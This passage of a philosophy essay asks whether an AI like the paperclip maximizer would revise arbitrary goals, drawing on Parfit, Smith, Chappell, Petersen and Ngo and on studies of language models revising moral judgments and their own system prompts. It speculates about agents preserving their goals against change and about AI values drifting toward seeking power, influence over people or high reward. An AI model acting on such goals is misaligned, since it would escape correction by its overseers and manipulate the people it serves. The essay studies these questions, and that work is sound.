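Suppose Clippy wants paperclips of every color except blue, and also wants its goal to pass some test of non-arbitrariness. Having a goal that passes is worth as much to it as *w* paperclips. Its present goal fails the test because of the exception for blue. A goal of promoting human welfare would pass, and so would a tidied goal of making paperclips of any color. If Clippy adopted the tidied goal, it would put some effort into blue paperclips, which don't count by its present standard, so it expects that it would make only 990,000 paperclips that do count.

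| Option | Score by Clippy's present standard | If *w* = 5,000 | If *w* = 50,000 | If *w* = 2,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tidy the goal | 990,000 + *w* | 995,000 | 1,040,000 | 2,990,000 |
| Switch to human welfare | 1,000 + *w* | 6,000 | 51,000 | 2,001,000 |

Switching to human welfare beats keeping the old goal only if *w* is more than 999,000. Tidying the old goal beats keeping it once *w* is more than 10,000, and it beats switching by 989,000 however large *w* is. A larger *w* means that Clippy cares more about the test, which makes it more willing to repair its goal but doesn't push it toward human welfare. Among all the goals that pass, Clippy will choose the one that leads to the most paperclips of the kind it already wants, so an agent applying its own standard will tend to make the smallest repair that passes.

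A stricter test could force a bigger change. If no paperclip goal could pass, and Clippy cared enough about passing, it would have to want something else. But before settling on human welfare, it would still look for a goal that sacrificed as few paperclips as possible, such as running an excellent stationery business. The wish could also come in degrees, so that Clippy valued a better goal more than one that only just passed. Clippy would then choose human welfare if it valued having that goal at least 989,000 paperclips more than having the tidied one. An agent like that might well reform itself completely, but because it already cared so much about having a better goal, it was hardly a paperclip maximizer to begin with.

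Under Gandhi's rule, Clippy gains nothing by deleting the wish and keeping the untidy goal. It judges the deletion by its present standard, which still includes the wish, and by that standard it would still have a goal that fails. A hedonistic agent might delete the wish, because afterward nothing would bother it.

### Mistaken means and conflicting goals

Many of the goals that people give up were only means, as paperclips were for the machine that wanted to please people. Bostrom suggests that human goals often seem to drift because we don't know precisely what our final goals are, so our beliefs about them may be all that changes. Müller and Cannon's person who grew up counting grains of sand could come to see the counting as pointless if it had really been a way of earning praise. Clippy can't discover that paperclips were only a means, because by definition it wants them for their own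 sake.

Goals can also conflict, as they may when a person wants to be both rich and generous. An agent with a utility function has already decided how much wealth it would give up to be more generous, so it faces a trade-off, and neither goal has to look mistaken. People usually haven't decided this, and often act on whichever wish feels stronger at the time. Goals that nothing could satisfy are a worse problem. An agent that wants every paperclip painted and none of them painted can't do what it wants until it gives up one demand or ranks them.

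Bostrom accepts that some people might change their final goals to make them more consistent, but sees no general reason for an agent to remove every incoherence. He gives the example of someone whose probabilities don't add up. A clever bookmaker can offer them a set of bets that each look favorable but together are certain to lose. Someone who never meets such a bookmaker, or never bets, loses little by having a few incoherent beliefs, and sorting them out takes effort. The same seems true of many inconsistencies in what an agent wants. When one does cause trouble, the agent can usually fix it by changing a detail or adding a rule for breaking ties.

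### When the world turns out to be different

A goal may fail in a more disturbing way when an agent learns more about the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model of the world may not include them at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's account of what the world contains.

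The rule for judging a change of goal doesn't help much here, because it scores every option by *U*, and *U* is undefined for a world described without atoms. So the agent has to extend its goal, and the old goal doesn't fully determine how.

De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into the states of the old one that it most resembles, then scoring it with the old utility function *U*. If φ is the translation, the utility of a new state *s* is *U*(φ(*s*)). If the translation is uncertain, φ gives probabilities over old states, and the agent averages their utilities using those probabilities.

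De Blanc tried this on a simple agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It wants to be at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program searched for a translation between the two models that would let each stand in for the other as well as possible in predicting where a move would take the agent and what it would see. In the best result from ten runs, the two ends of the new corridor matched the two ends of the old one, so the agent should still go to the right end. The new middle location matched each of the old inner locations with a probability of about one half.

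De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take far too much computing for a large model. It also stays close to the old goal by design, because he required similar models to have similar translations. So the corridor example doesn't show that every agent would keep its goal nearly intact through such a crisis. De Blanc allows, as a stretch, that the agent might stand one step from the right end, since the corridor is longer than it had thought. But even that position is close to the original goal. An agent that learns that atoms aren't fundamental has to work out what "temperature" now means, and it is hard to see why this would make it start caring about justice.

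### Petersen's argument

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) argues that gaps in a machine's goal could lead it to ethics, because a machine that has to work out what its goal means will have to reason about goals in general.

He starts by showing how vague Clippy's goal is. Do staples count as paperclips? Do clips only 20 nanometers long count, though they couldn't hold real paper? What about clips exactly like the ones on our desks, in a universe with no paper left and nobody to use it? Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so Clippy would have to learn part of its final goal for itself.

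But learning a final goal seems impossible. If Clippy adjusts its goal for a reason, the old version must have failed to meet some further standard, and that standard looks like Clippy's real final goal. If Clippy has no reason, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume, who thought beliefs can't change what we want unless we already have some other goal.

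Petersen appeals to coherence, which is roughly how well an agent's goals and beliefs fit together. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning about goals but too formal to be a goal itself. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value warmth and good cheer over money, we could say that he always wanted to be happy and has found a better means. But happiness is such a vague aim that finding out what it consists of is hard to tell apart from finding out what to want. This makes the line between final goals and means less sharp than Gandhi's rule suggests.

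The rest of Petersen's argument moves from coherence to ethics. A coherent agent makes plans that its future selves will carry out, but what counts as a future self is often unclear for software, which can be copied, split and merged. Bostrom suggests that we might tell such agents apart by their "teleological threads", the goals that run through their successive versions. Petersen infers that Clippy would treat any descendant that shares its goal much like a future self. He adds that the thread also runs back to Clippy's designers, who aimed it at their goals just as Clippy aims its successors at its own. Finding out what the designers wanted is therefore at least highly relevant to finding out what Clippy wants. People want paperclips they can use, and Clippy would see that turning people into paperclips defeats the purpose.

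Even if Clippy's designer was a mad scientist bent on revenge against an old boss at an office supply store, her goals grew out of other people's, and Petersen thinks no sharp lines separate one person's goals from another's. Clippy would end up looking for coherence among everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

The backward step seems the weakest. Clippy has a good reason to care what its successors want, because that affects how many paperclips they will make. What its designers wanted matters to it only if they can still interfere, or if its goal was to do what they meant. In the second case, it had a fairly good goal from the start. Otherwise, it could fill the gaps in its goal differently, for instance by counting the smallest clips it can make. That reading is just as coherent as one that requires paperclips to be useful.

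Petersen's own example of coherence reasoning has a similar difficulty. Bostrom favors a proposal in which a machine considers many possible utility functions and weights each by the probability that it is the right one. The machine assigns these probabilities using what he calls a value criterion. Petersen points out that this is coherence reasoning, because the machine would use its beliefs to work out its goals and its goals to decide what to find out. But the criterion determines which utility functions count as likely, and Petersen says it is a mystery how anyone could specify it. If one machine looked for what humanity would want on reflection and another looked for whatever best fits the factory's operating manual, both could reason flawlessly and end up with very different goals.

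Petersen grants the philosopher Allan Gibbard's point that there could apparently be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. He also concedes that someone might be able to specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy, shape and size, so that Clippy had nothing left to learn. In that case, he says, we would still be in serious trouble. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent.

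### Where coherence leads

Coherence might also change an agent's goals gradually. One way, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes in *Value systematization*, is for the agent to come to represent its values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists did something similar with their beliefs when they came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

According to Ngo, an agent that does this is balancing simplicity against conservatism, his term for preserving its existing values and goals. Utilitarians begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximizing welfare. They accept some conclusions that most people find hard to accept, because simplicity matters more to them. Less drastic changes are more common. Someone who cares about family and friends may come to care about a much wider circle, and a child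 who likes winning games may become an adult who wants to achieve great things.

These changes go well beyond tidying up. But the complaint about Clippy succeeds only if systematization leads agents with very different values toward similar ones, and Ngo's examples of what might happen in advanced AI systems suggest that it wouldn't.

| Values the AI starts with | What they might become |
|---|---|
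| Curiosity, getting more tools, stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Emotional connections with people, appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
| Human morality, coordinating with other AIs | Benevolence toward other agents |
| Obedience, human morality | Doing what the human would have wanted in an idealized setting |
| Obedience, appearing trustworthy | Getting high reward |

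These are guesses about future systems, not observations, but much may depend on the starting point. An AI's obedience might turn into a concern for what people would ideally want or into a desire for reward, depending on what else the AI values.

Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. An AI that wants resources in general might be trained further in a setting where money is the only resource. Wanting money would then earn as much reward as wanting resources, and if wanting money is simpler, the broader value might disappear. Ngo adds that people do little systematizing outside morality. For example, hardly anyone tries to derive their taste in food from a few principles. He says AI systems may systematize even less than people do.

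Clippy has only one value, so it has nothing to systematize. Ngo describes machines like Clippy as what an agent might become if it took systematization to an extreme. He doubts that many agents would go that far, because their earlier versions would find such a goal alien and undesirable. Gandhi refuses the pill for the same reason, and here refusing would keep an agent's more human-like values from turning into Clippy's.

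In some of Ngo's cases, the agent doesn't choose the change. Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, and this process might simplify the agent's values even if the agent has no motive to change them. Ngo also considers an agent that works out which broader values would best sum up the ones it has. If it follows Gandhi's rule, it will adopt them only if doing so serves its present values or if it has a second-order preference for a more orderly set.

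### Arguing with language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, resemble the untidy agents that Petersen and Ngo have in mind more than they resemble Clippy. Researchers can argue with them and measure what happens. The experiments described here test the complaint about Clippy only indirectly, because in none of them did researchers tell a model that its final goal was arbitrary. But they do show something about how models revise their stated moral views and how consistency affects those views.

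In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then reminded each model of its answer and gave it an argument for a different one. If the new answer was one or two points away, the models moved 30 to 50 percent of the way toward it on average. If it was four or more points away, they moved only 7 to 24 percent. Worse arguments for distant answers don't seem to explain this, because controlling for how clear and persuasive each argument was changed the effect of distance by only 3 to 19 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception and adopted distant answers more readily.

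Most of the models made small revisions more readily than large ones, which looks a little like an agent choosing the smallest repair. But a model that changes its answer to one dilemma may only be yielding to the argument it was given, and its deeper aims may not have changed.

In another part of the study, Wang and Koch presented a dilemma again, along with an answer the model had not preferred. When they described this as the model's own previous answer, GPT-4o adopted it 91 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent when they attributed it to the user and 17 percent when they attributed it to another AI. Newer models adopted their supposed earlier answers less often, in 12 to 42 percent of cases. Wang and Koch then argued for the answer the model had originally preferred. Seven of the eight models kept 26 to 47 percent of the planted answers, and the eighth, Qwen-2.5, kept 86 percent.

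These models were consistent, in a way, but with a past the experimenters had made up. An agent that tries to stay consistent with its own views will follow them even if someone else put them there.

The way a discussion is set up can matter as much as what anyone says in it. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had three older models debate who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit, chosen because they had divided human commenters most. In one format, two models gave their verdicts at the same time, and if they disagreed, each read the other's reasons and answered again, for up to four rounds. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 3.1 percent of disputes when it faced Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in 0.6 percent when it faced Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28 to 41 percent. But when the models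 spoke in turn, so that later speakers had already heard the earlier verdicts, GPT-4.1 conformed a good deal more than Claude did. If the models were converging on the better argument, the speaking order should have made much less difference.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested whether arguing well makes a model judge well. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels, used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfill both conflicting duties, and trained Gemma-4, a small Google model, to argue about them. The model compared pairs of its own arguments and earned a reward for the ones it preferred.

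Training made the model more consistent, but its judgment didn't improve to match. On dilemmas with no clear answer, reversing the order of the two options changed its verdict 6.6 percent of the time, down from 14.3 percent before training. When the researchers gave it both sides of a personal conflict, it sided with whoever was telling the story almost as often as before (44.0 percent, down from 45.3). It accepted the assumptions built into a user's question slightly more often, and it picked the right moral for a fable less often (53.4 percent, down from 56.5). This is one small model and one training method, but it shows that a model's verdicts can become more consistent without its judgment getting better.

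The models in Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) are the closest thing to a reflecting agent in these studies. Stroganov let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt, tried out new versions in test conversations, and could stop when it saw nothing left to improve. In some of the 54 runs, the model was told to become better or happier, and in the others it had no assigned goal.

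Whether a model stopped depended more on which model it was than on what Stroganov had asked it to do. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped in all 18 of their runs, usually after a few rounds, and rejected about 70 percent of their own drafts. GPT-4o rejected fewer than 4 percent and stopped in one run out of nine. Stroganov let one of its runs continue for 101 rounds, and it was still making changes at the end. It replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic", and described the result as a remarkable evolution. All three models had the same power to revise themselves, but they apparently had different standards for what counts as an improvement, which led to the different results.

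Honesty, clarity and curiosity came up in the prompts of all six models and lasted through many rounds of rewriting. This is weak evidence that reflection leads different minds to the same values, because all six had already been trained as helpful assistants and may have started with similar values. Stroganov also measured only the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. A better test would start with models trained to have very different goals and see whether rewriting their own instructions brought them any closer together.

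## Is it irrational to treat like cases differently for no reason?

An agent can consistently make a distinction that nobody else sees a reason for. For example, it might ignore pain on the same day every week. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) used cases like this to argue that some patterns of concern are irrational in themselves, even when the person has all the facts right.

### Tuesdays and miles

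Parfit was arguing against followers of Hume, who think a desire can be criticized only if it rests on faulty beliefs. He still accepts that some strange desires aren't irrational. Many people hate the squeak of chalk but don't mind similar squeaks, and Parfit says this is odd but can't be irrational, because nobody needs a reason to dislike a sensation. He also says it isn't irrational to want parsley on the moon, an example he takes from Thomas Nagel, if one simply likes the idea, and he calls this desire "an excellent whim". He thinks it is most plausible to call people irrational when they choose between future pains and pleasures, knowing how much they will dislike or enjoy each one.

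Parfit's main example is a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference. He cares a great deal, and equally, about how he will feel on every future day except Tuesdays. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one it hurts, and that Tuesday is just a name on a calendar. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds that day's pain as much as anyone would.

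The man prefers the agony simply because it will be on a Tuesday, and Parfit replies, "This is no reason." Some people have reasons for choosing the worse of two pains. They may see it as a penance or hope it will toughen them. The man has no such reason, and Parfit concludes, "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

In Parfit's other example, Within-a-Mile Altruism, a man cares greatly about everyone who lives less than a mile from his home. He gives generously if a fire or flood affects them, but gives nothing to people a mile and a quarter away. He does this because he cares much less about those people's suffering, not as a policy to limit his spending. Parfit objects to the cutoff. If one stranger is suffering just inside the mile and another just outside it, the difference in distance is no reason to care less about the second. He doesn't object to people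 caring more about their own community, and he says that someone who cares about nobody else may be deplorable without being irrational.

Parfit faults both men because their concern falls off with a property that is "purely positional, and which draws an arbitrary line". A positional property concerns when or where a pain occurs, not what it is like. Many people care less about pains further in the future, which is also positional, but their concern at least shrinks in proportion to the delay, and Parfit says this is perhaps defensible. So he imagines a cruder version, a man who cares equally about everything in the next 12 months and half as much about everything after that. This man would rather have three weeks of pain 13 months from now than two weeks of pain 11 months from now, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Parfit asks how the difference between 52 weeks and 53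 could be a reason to care half as much.

Clippy doesn't treat like cases differently. It values every paperclip equally, regardless of time or place, and it doesn't favor some people over others because it cares about none of them. Parfit also says that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, which would apply to Clippy. But that charge is about what an agent wants, and a man who treats Tuesdays differently wants much the same things as everyone else.

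### Unsystematic or unsupported

Most people who hear about the Tuesday man agree that something is wrong with him. It is harder to say what is wrong, and the answer affects whether he could find the fault himself.

One answer is that his preferences are unsystematic. The philosopher Michael Smith developed this idea in *The Moral Problem* (1994) and looks back on it in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024). He holds that some intrinsic desires, meaning desires for things for their own sake, are open to criticism if they aren't suitably general or don't belong to a coherent and unified set. He compares this with how people revise their moral principles. Someone who thinks it wrong to lie to friends and wrong to lie to strangers can replace both principles with a broader one, and will feel some pressure to drop an unexplained exception. Similarly, "pain matters" is more unified than "pain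 matters, except on future Tuesdays".

This standard is procedural: it tests how coherent a set of desires is, regardless of what they are for. A man who sought out pain every day of the week would meet it better than the Tuesday man. If the standard is correct, a machine could use it to check its own goals without knowing anything about what is worth wanting.

Parfit rejects this diagnosis in his later book *On What Matters*. The philosopher Richard Chappell quotes Parfit's definition of an arbitrary distinction in a blog post, *Natural Arbitrariness* (2010). On this definition, a preference between two things is arbitrary when nothing about either of them is a reason to have it. If the choice is between a severe pain on Tuesday and a mild one on Wednesday, preferring the severe pain is arbitrary, because it will hurt more and the day it comes on is no reason to choose it. Preferring the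 mild pain isn't arbitrary, because how a pain feels gives people a reason to avoid it.

The definition works only if reasons don't depend on desires. Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons*, describes a simple theory on which people have a reason to do something if and only if it might help to fulfill one of their present desires. The Tuesday man wants to avoid pain on Wednesday and doesn't care about pain on Tuesday, so moving his operation to Tuesday gets him what he wants. If this theory were true, the date would give him a reason to prefer Tuesday, and his preference wouldn't be arbitrary. The same would be true of nearly anyone's preferences, since having them would help to supply the reasons for them. To call the man's preference arbitrary, Parfit has to say that the date gives him no reason, whatever he cares about.

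Parfit holds that reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving, and that no desire provides a reason by itself. A desire can still matter indirectly. If the man were going to lie awake dreading an operation on Wednesday, that distress would give him some reason to have it on Tuesday instead, but his preference alone does not.

*On What Matters* also distinguishes two ways of being rational. People are procedurally rational if they deliberate well, which includes fully imagining the effects of their acts, judging probabilities correctly and avoiding wishful thinking. To be substantively rational, they must also want what they have decisive reason to want, such as to avoid future agony. On Parfit's view, the Tuesday man could deliberate flawlessly and still fail in the second way. His deliberation would not show him his mistake unless he also responded to the reasons Parfit thinks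 he is missing.

### Pain under a new moon

In *Natural Arbitrariness*, Chappell proposes a way to call the Tuesday man arbitrary without mentioning reasons, based on the difference between natural and conventional properties. How much a pain hurts is a natural fact about it, but whether it falls on a Tuesday depends on a convention. If everyone agreed to shift the names of the days by one, the Tuesday man would start caring about different pains, although the pains themselves would not have changed. He treats naturally similar cases differently, and a person could point this out without taking any view on what is worth wanting.

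A reader objected that caring about a convention isn't always crazy, since people want to shake hands with their right hand. Chappell replied that it would be crazy to want this for its own sake. People usually want it because they want to be polite.

The proposal works less well for the Within-a-Mile altruist. The mile is a conventional unit, but distance is as natural a property as any. At most, the proposal counts against his choice of a round number, but he would be no more reasonable if his concern stopped at 1,743 meters because of some quirk in his brain.

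Chappell himself doesn't think the proposal saves the procedural account, and he gives a counterexample. He imagines an agent whose concern about future pain follows the phases of the moon. The agent cares fully about pain under a full moon, half as much about pain under a half-moon, and not at all about pain under a new moon, even if the sky is cloudy and nobody can tell what the moon is doing. If *p* is the amount of pain and *m* is the fraction of the moon's face that is lit, the agent acts to minimize

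*m* × *p*.

An agent might weigh pain by how much of the moon is lit, so that ten units of pain under a half-moon count as five and any amount under a new moon counts as zero. This agent would choose agony under a new moon over a pinprick under a full moon. The phases of the moon are natural, and the agent's rule is general and has no exceptions. Chappell sees no straightforward procedural objection to the rule, but he still finds the agent's preferences "objectively crazy".

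The case also casts doubt on part of what Parfit wrote in 1984. The moon agent's concern rises and falls smoothly, with no sharp line, yet the preference seems about as bad as the Tuesday man's. So the sharp line was probably never the main fault. Parfit's later definition easily covers the moon agent, because under that definition the phase of the moon gives nobody a reason to care less about pain.

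Another reader of Chappell's post found a deeper problem with the rule that one should treat like cases alike. No two events are exactly alike, since they happen at different times or in different places. The Tuesday man can therefore say that he has never treated like cases differently, because a pain on Tuesday and an equal pain on Wednesday have different dates. Anyone who answers that the date is irrelevant has to say what makes a difference relevant, which is hard to do without appealing to the kind of reasons Parfit believes in.

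The reader suggested a few solutions, one of which was to let an informed agent decide. Suppose someone who lives underground has a painful evening and later learns that there was a half-moon at the time. The reader thought that this person, if rational, would admit that the moon had nothing to do with how bad it was. Chappell answered that most of us would admit this but the moon agent wouldn't. Locked away from the sky, the moon agent would explain "between screams" that it was too early to say how bad this was, because that depended on the moon. The reader also suggested counting a distinction as arbitrary if it doesn't follow from a general rule. This is roughly Smith's idea again, and the moon agent's distinction passes this test.

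The demand for unity also has no obvious stopping point. If the Tuesday man should extend his concern from six days to all seven, someone could tell him to extend it from himself to other people, and then to animals and plants. Some of these steps seem like improvements and others seem silly, but the silly ones unify his concerns just as much. In the end he would care about everything equally and have no reason to prefer anything. To stop sooner, he needs to know which differences matter. Clippy has only one value to unify, so it would pass Smith's test more easily than most people do.

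### Getting more out of coherence

Smith says Parfit's objections to the demand for unity don't move him, because at best they show that some intrinsic desires escape it. Hills (2008) goes further in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, arguing that rational deliberation doesn't require people to make their desires systematic at all. Smith does concede that the demand isn't enough. People want very different things without any failure of generality, coherence or unity, so a set of desires can meet the demand and still be arbitrary in the sense of being peculiar to one person.

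*The Moral Problem* tried to fix this by adding that a desire is arbitrary unless everyone whose beliefs and desires were beyond criticism would share it. Agreement among everyone who actually exists wouldn't be enough. If they all wanted nothing but pleasure, Smith says, that would still be an accident, and other people might have wanted something else. So every possible being, including the moon agent, would have to end up with the same desires after reasoning perfectly.

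Smith now thinks his argument that ideal reasoners would agree failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each takes the other's premises seriously, finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them, and works out a coherent view. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon doesn't. If ideal reasoners must agree, at least one of them has made a mistake, but nobody can say which without already knowing what is worth wanting. In his book, Smith had tried to identify bad reasoners by their groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he couldn't say what counts as either without assuming the answer.

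Smith has since looked for a better argument in what it is to be an agent. In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, he sketches one that would condemn Future-Tuesday-Indifference on grounds of coherence alone. It starts from a rational agent's abilities to believe things for good reasons and to get what it wants. These can interfere with each other, as in wishful thinking, when a person's wants distort their beliefs. Smith argues that to keep the two in harmony, a fully coherent agent must have a dominant desire not to interfere with anyone's use of these abilities, now or later, and another to help make sure that it and others have them. Agony wrecks both abilities, so a fully coherent agent would want to avoid it on Tuesdays as much as on any other day.

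If this works, the Tuesday man is at odds with himself and could discover this by reflection. But Smith says he isn't giving the full argument, and there are gaps in what he does give. The agent wants to avoid agony only to keep its abilities intact, and Smith suggests that this disabling effect may be exactly what distinguishes agony from mere pain. The argument would then not count against a man who picked a nasty but bearable pain on Tuesday over a slight one on Wednesday. It is also unclear why a mind's coherence should depend on what it wants for other minds. That step matters most for Clippy, which could very carefully protect its own ability to think and act while taking no interest in anyone else's.

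### Can anyone do better than the Tuesday man?

Hubin, who holds that a preference is arbitrary only relative to some standard, replies to Parfit on the Tuesday case. He points out that Parfit set out to show that a desire could be irrational, but his example is a pattern of concern. Wanting to avoid pain on Wednesday isn't odd, and the man's attitude to Tuesday is just the lack of a desire, so the two look strange only together. Hubin doesn't rest his case on this, because he thinks that someone with his views will want to defend patterns of concern as well.

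His main reply is that the man can't justify his pattern of concern, as Parfit challenges him to, without ceasing to be the kind of case that Parfit wanted to discuss. Suppose the man said that Tuesdays were special in some way that made it sensible to ignore them. His indifference would then rest on that belief and a desire to ignore days that are special in this way, so it would no longer be basic.

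Hubin then asks whether the rest of us would do any better. An ordinary person asked why they care about Tuesday's pain could say that it will hurt just as much as Wednesday's, but the Tuesday man knows this too, and it doesn't move him. Hubin says Parfit needs to give a sense of "reason" in which ordinary people have a reason for their basic desires and the Tuesday man has none for his.

Parfit's later work does offer such a sense, since he holds that what agony is like gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it. He thinks this is obvious, and it is easier to believe than most claims in ethics. But a follower of Hubin can accept that agony is awful and still ask what mistake in reasoning the man has made. One objection to Hubin's position is that it implies that a man who knowingly chooses a day of agony to avoid a twinge the day after may be reasoning as well as anyone else.

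In *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, Sobel (2011) tries to avoid this problem while keeping the idea that reasons come from an agent's own attitudes. He starts from Parfit's distinction between disliking a sensation and having a meta-hedonic desire, which is a desire about being in that disliked state. People dislike a sensation only while they are having it, but they can have the meta-hedonic desire in advance. The Tuesday man's dislikes are normal, so he will hate the pain when it comes, but on Monday he lacks the desire to avoid that state.

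Parfit argues that views like Hubin's can't count the dislike the man will feel on Tuesday, because a dislike isn't a desire and because these views count only the desires a person has now, or would have now after informed deliberation. Sobel replies that a dislike may well be a kind of desire, and that it would be an especially trustworthy kind, since someone in pain has excellent information about what they are reacting to. He also thinks Parfit understands the opposing view too narrowly. If the man's reaction on Tuesday can count, then he has a reason on Monday to avoid the operation, and that reason comes from him rather than from an outside standard. He may not feel its force on Monday, though, because he doesn't care then how he will react on Tuesday.

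### A man who doesn't mind

Sobel's reply works only if the man hates the pain when it comes. The philosopher Sharon Street questioned this assumption in her 2009 paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". In another blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Chappell says that she distinguishes two versions of the case. In the first, which is Parfit's, the man's preferences change at midnight and he regrets what he arranged the day before. In the second, he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain before, during and after it.

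Street defends the stable man. She argues that once we imagine him in vivid detail, he no longer seems so obviously irrational. He stays indifferent to the pain when it arrives on Tuesday, so perhaps he is calm and doesn't really suffer. Chappell compares him to a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the pain of hot coals. Street calls her man Indy and supposes that some bizarre evolutionary history has given him a regular cycle of detachment that happens to fall on Tuesdays.

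Chappell objects that this is no longer the case Parfit had in mind. If Indy doesn't suffer on Tuesdays, it is sensible for him to prefer having his pain then, much as someone might schedule a filling for when the anesthetic will be working. His attitude doesn't even depend on knowing the date. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one morning that he had stopped minding pain and conclude that it must be Tuesday. He cares about how much he suffers, and the day of the week is only a sign of that.

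So Chappell proposes a third version. This man has the same psychology all week, and pain feels the same to him every day, but his preferences refer to Tuesday as such. If he mistakes Tuesday for Wednesday, the pain will be as agonizing as ever. To tell him apart from Indy, Chappell gives each of them a choice involving an experience machine, an imaginary device that can produce any experience.

1. On Tuesday, the machine will give him the full experience of intense suffering. If necessary it will make him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain.
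2. On Wednesday, the machine will give him moderate suffering.

Chappell thinks Indy's choice is a problem for Street either way. If Indy is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays, he will pick the first option, but then he no longer seems reasonable. If he picks the second, he is sane, but he turns out to care about suffering on Tuesdays after all.

This looks like a good answer to the defense as Chappell reports it, because the machine removes the detachment that made Indy seem reasonable. But it doesn't show that the man who picks the first option is inconsistent or has misunderstood anything. Chappell ends by saying that genuine Future-Tuesday-Indifference seems intuitively as irrational as ever, but the example won't give that intuition to someone who lacks it. The case is also of limited use against the orthogonality thesis, because the man already knows exactly how much Tuesday will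 hurt.

### Paying to undo it

The man whose preferences flip at midnight has a problem that doesn't depend on anyone's intuitions. Chappell, following Street, describes the man's Monday and Tuesday selves as effectively at war. A small example shows how this conflict harms him.

Suppose he has an appointment on Wednesday for a procedure that will cause 1 unit of pain. The clinic could do it on Tuesday instead, but without the good anesthetic, so it would cause 10 units. A dollar matters to him as much as a unit of pain. On Monday he doesn't care about Tuesday's pain, so he pays 50 cents to move the appointment forward. Once Tuesday begins, he cares about that day's pain in the normal way, so he pays $5 to avoid the 10 units by moving the appointment back to Wednesday.

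| What happens | Total cost by Monday's standard | Total cost by Tuesday's standard |
|---|---|---|
| He leaves the appointment on Wednesday | 1 | 1 |
| He moves it to Tuesday and goes through with it | 0.50 | 10.50 |
| He moves it to Tuesday and then moves it back | 6.50 | 6.50 |

He ends up with the same appointment he started with and has spent $5.50. Each choice made sense to him when he made it, but the result is the worst of the three outcomes by Monday's standard and, by Tuesday's standard, still much worse than leaving the appointment alone.

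If he can foresee this, he has a motive to avoid it. The simplest way is to leave the appointment where it is, at a cost of 1. By Monday's standard, he would do better if the clinic offered a Tuesday booking that he couldn't change, and he would pay up to another 50 cents for it.

He might also change his own preferences. If he follows Gandhi's rule and judges the change by what he cares about on Monday, he has two obvious options. He could start caring about future Tuesdays, like everyone else. He would then keep the Wednesday appointment, at a cost of 1, which is no better than what foresight already gets him. Or he could stop caring about Tuesday's pain on Tuesdays too. He would then move the appointment and leave it there, at a cost of 50 cents. So he has a motive to become the stable man, which means losing the concern for Tuesday's pain that most people would call sane.

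Thinking about this on a Tuesday would make little difference. He would refuse a change that took effect at once, because he cares about today's pain, but he would happily arrange for it to happen by next Tuesday, which is a future Tuesday. He would have a motive to start caring about every day only if the better repairs weren't available, so that he could neither stop himself from moving appointments back and forth nor make his indifference last through Tuesday. Caring about every day would then save him $5.50 each time.

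Even then, he would be responding to the change in his preferences, not to anything wrong with ignoring Tuesdays. A woman who loved her garden every day except Sunday, when she was indifferent to it, could lose money in the same way. She might plant bulbs on Saturday and sell them on Sunday for less than she would pay to buy them back on Monday. Her losses would not show that anything was wrong with gardening.

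The stable man moves his appointment to Tuesday, goes through with it and pays 50 cents. In Chappell's version, he suffers ten times as much as he needed to. But he gives that suffering zero weight whatever day he considers it, so he never pays to undo what he did, never looks back on it as a loss and has no motive to change. The same is true of the moon agent, who weighs each pain by the moon at the time of the pain, not at the time of choosing.

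The Within-a-Mile altruist's concern is stable only as long as he stays put. Suppose he is about to move to a town 50 miles away and his concern will follow his home. This week he would let the town's flood defenses crumble to save a few dollars, but next month, after moving, he would pay a good deal to rebuild them. If he thinks about this before he moves, by Gandhi's rule he has a motive to keep his future self from switching, because the people he cares about now are his current neighbors. He could solve this by fixing the circle permanently around his old house, which would make his concern stable, though it would still stop at exactly one mile.

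## Are complicated goals more arbitrary than simple ones?

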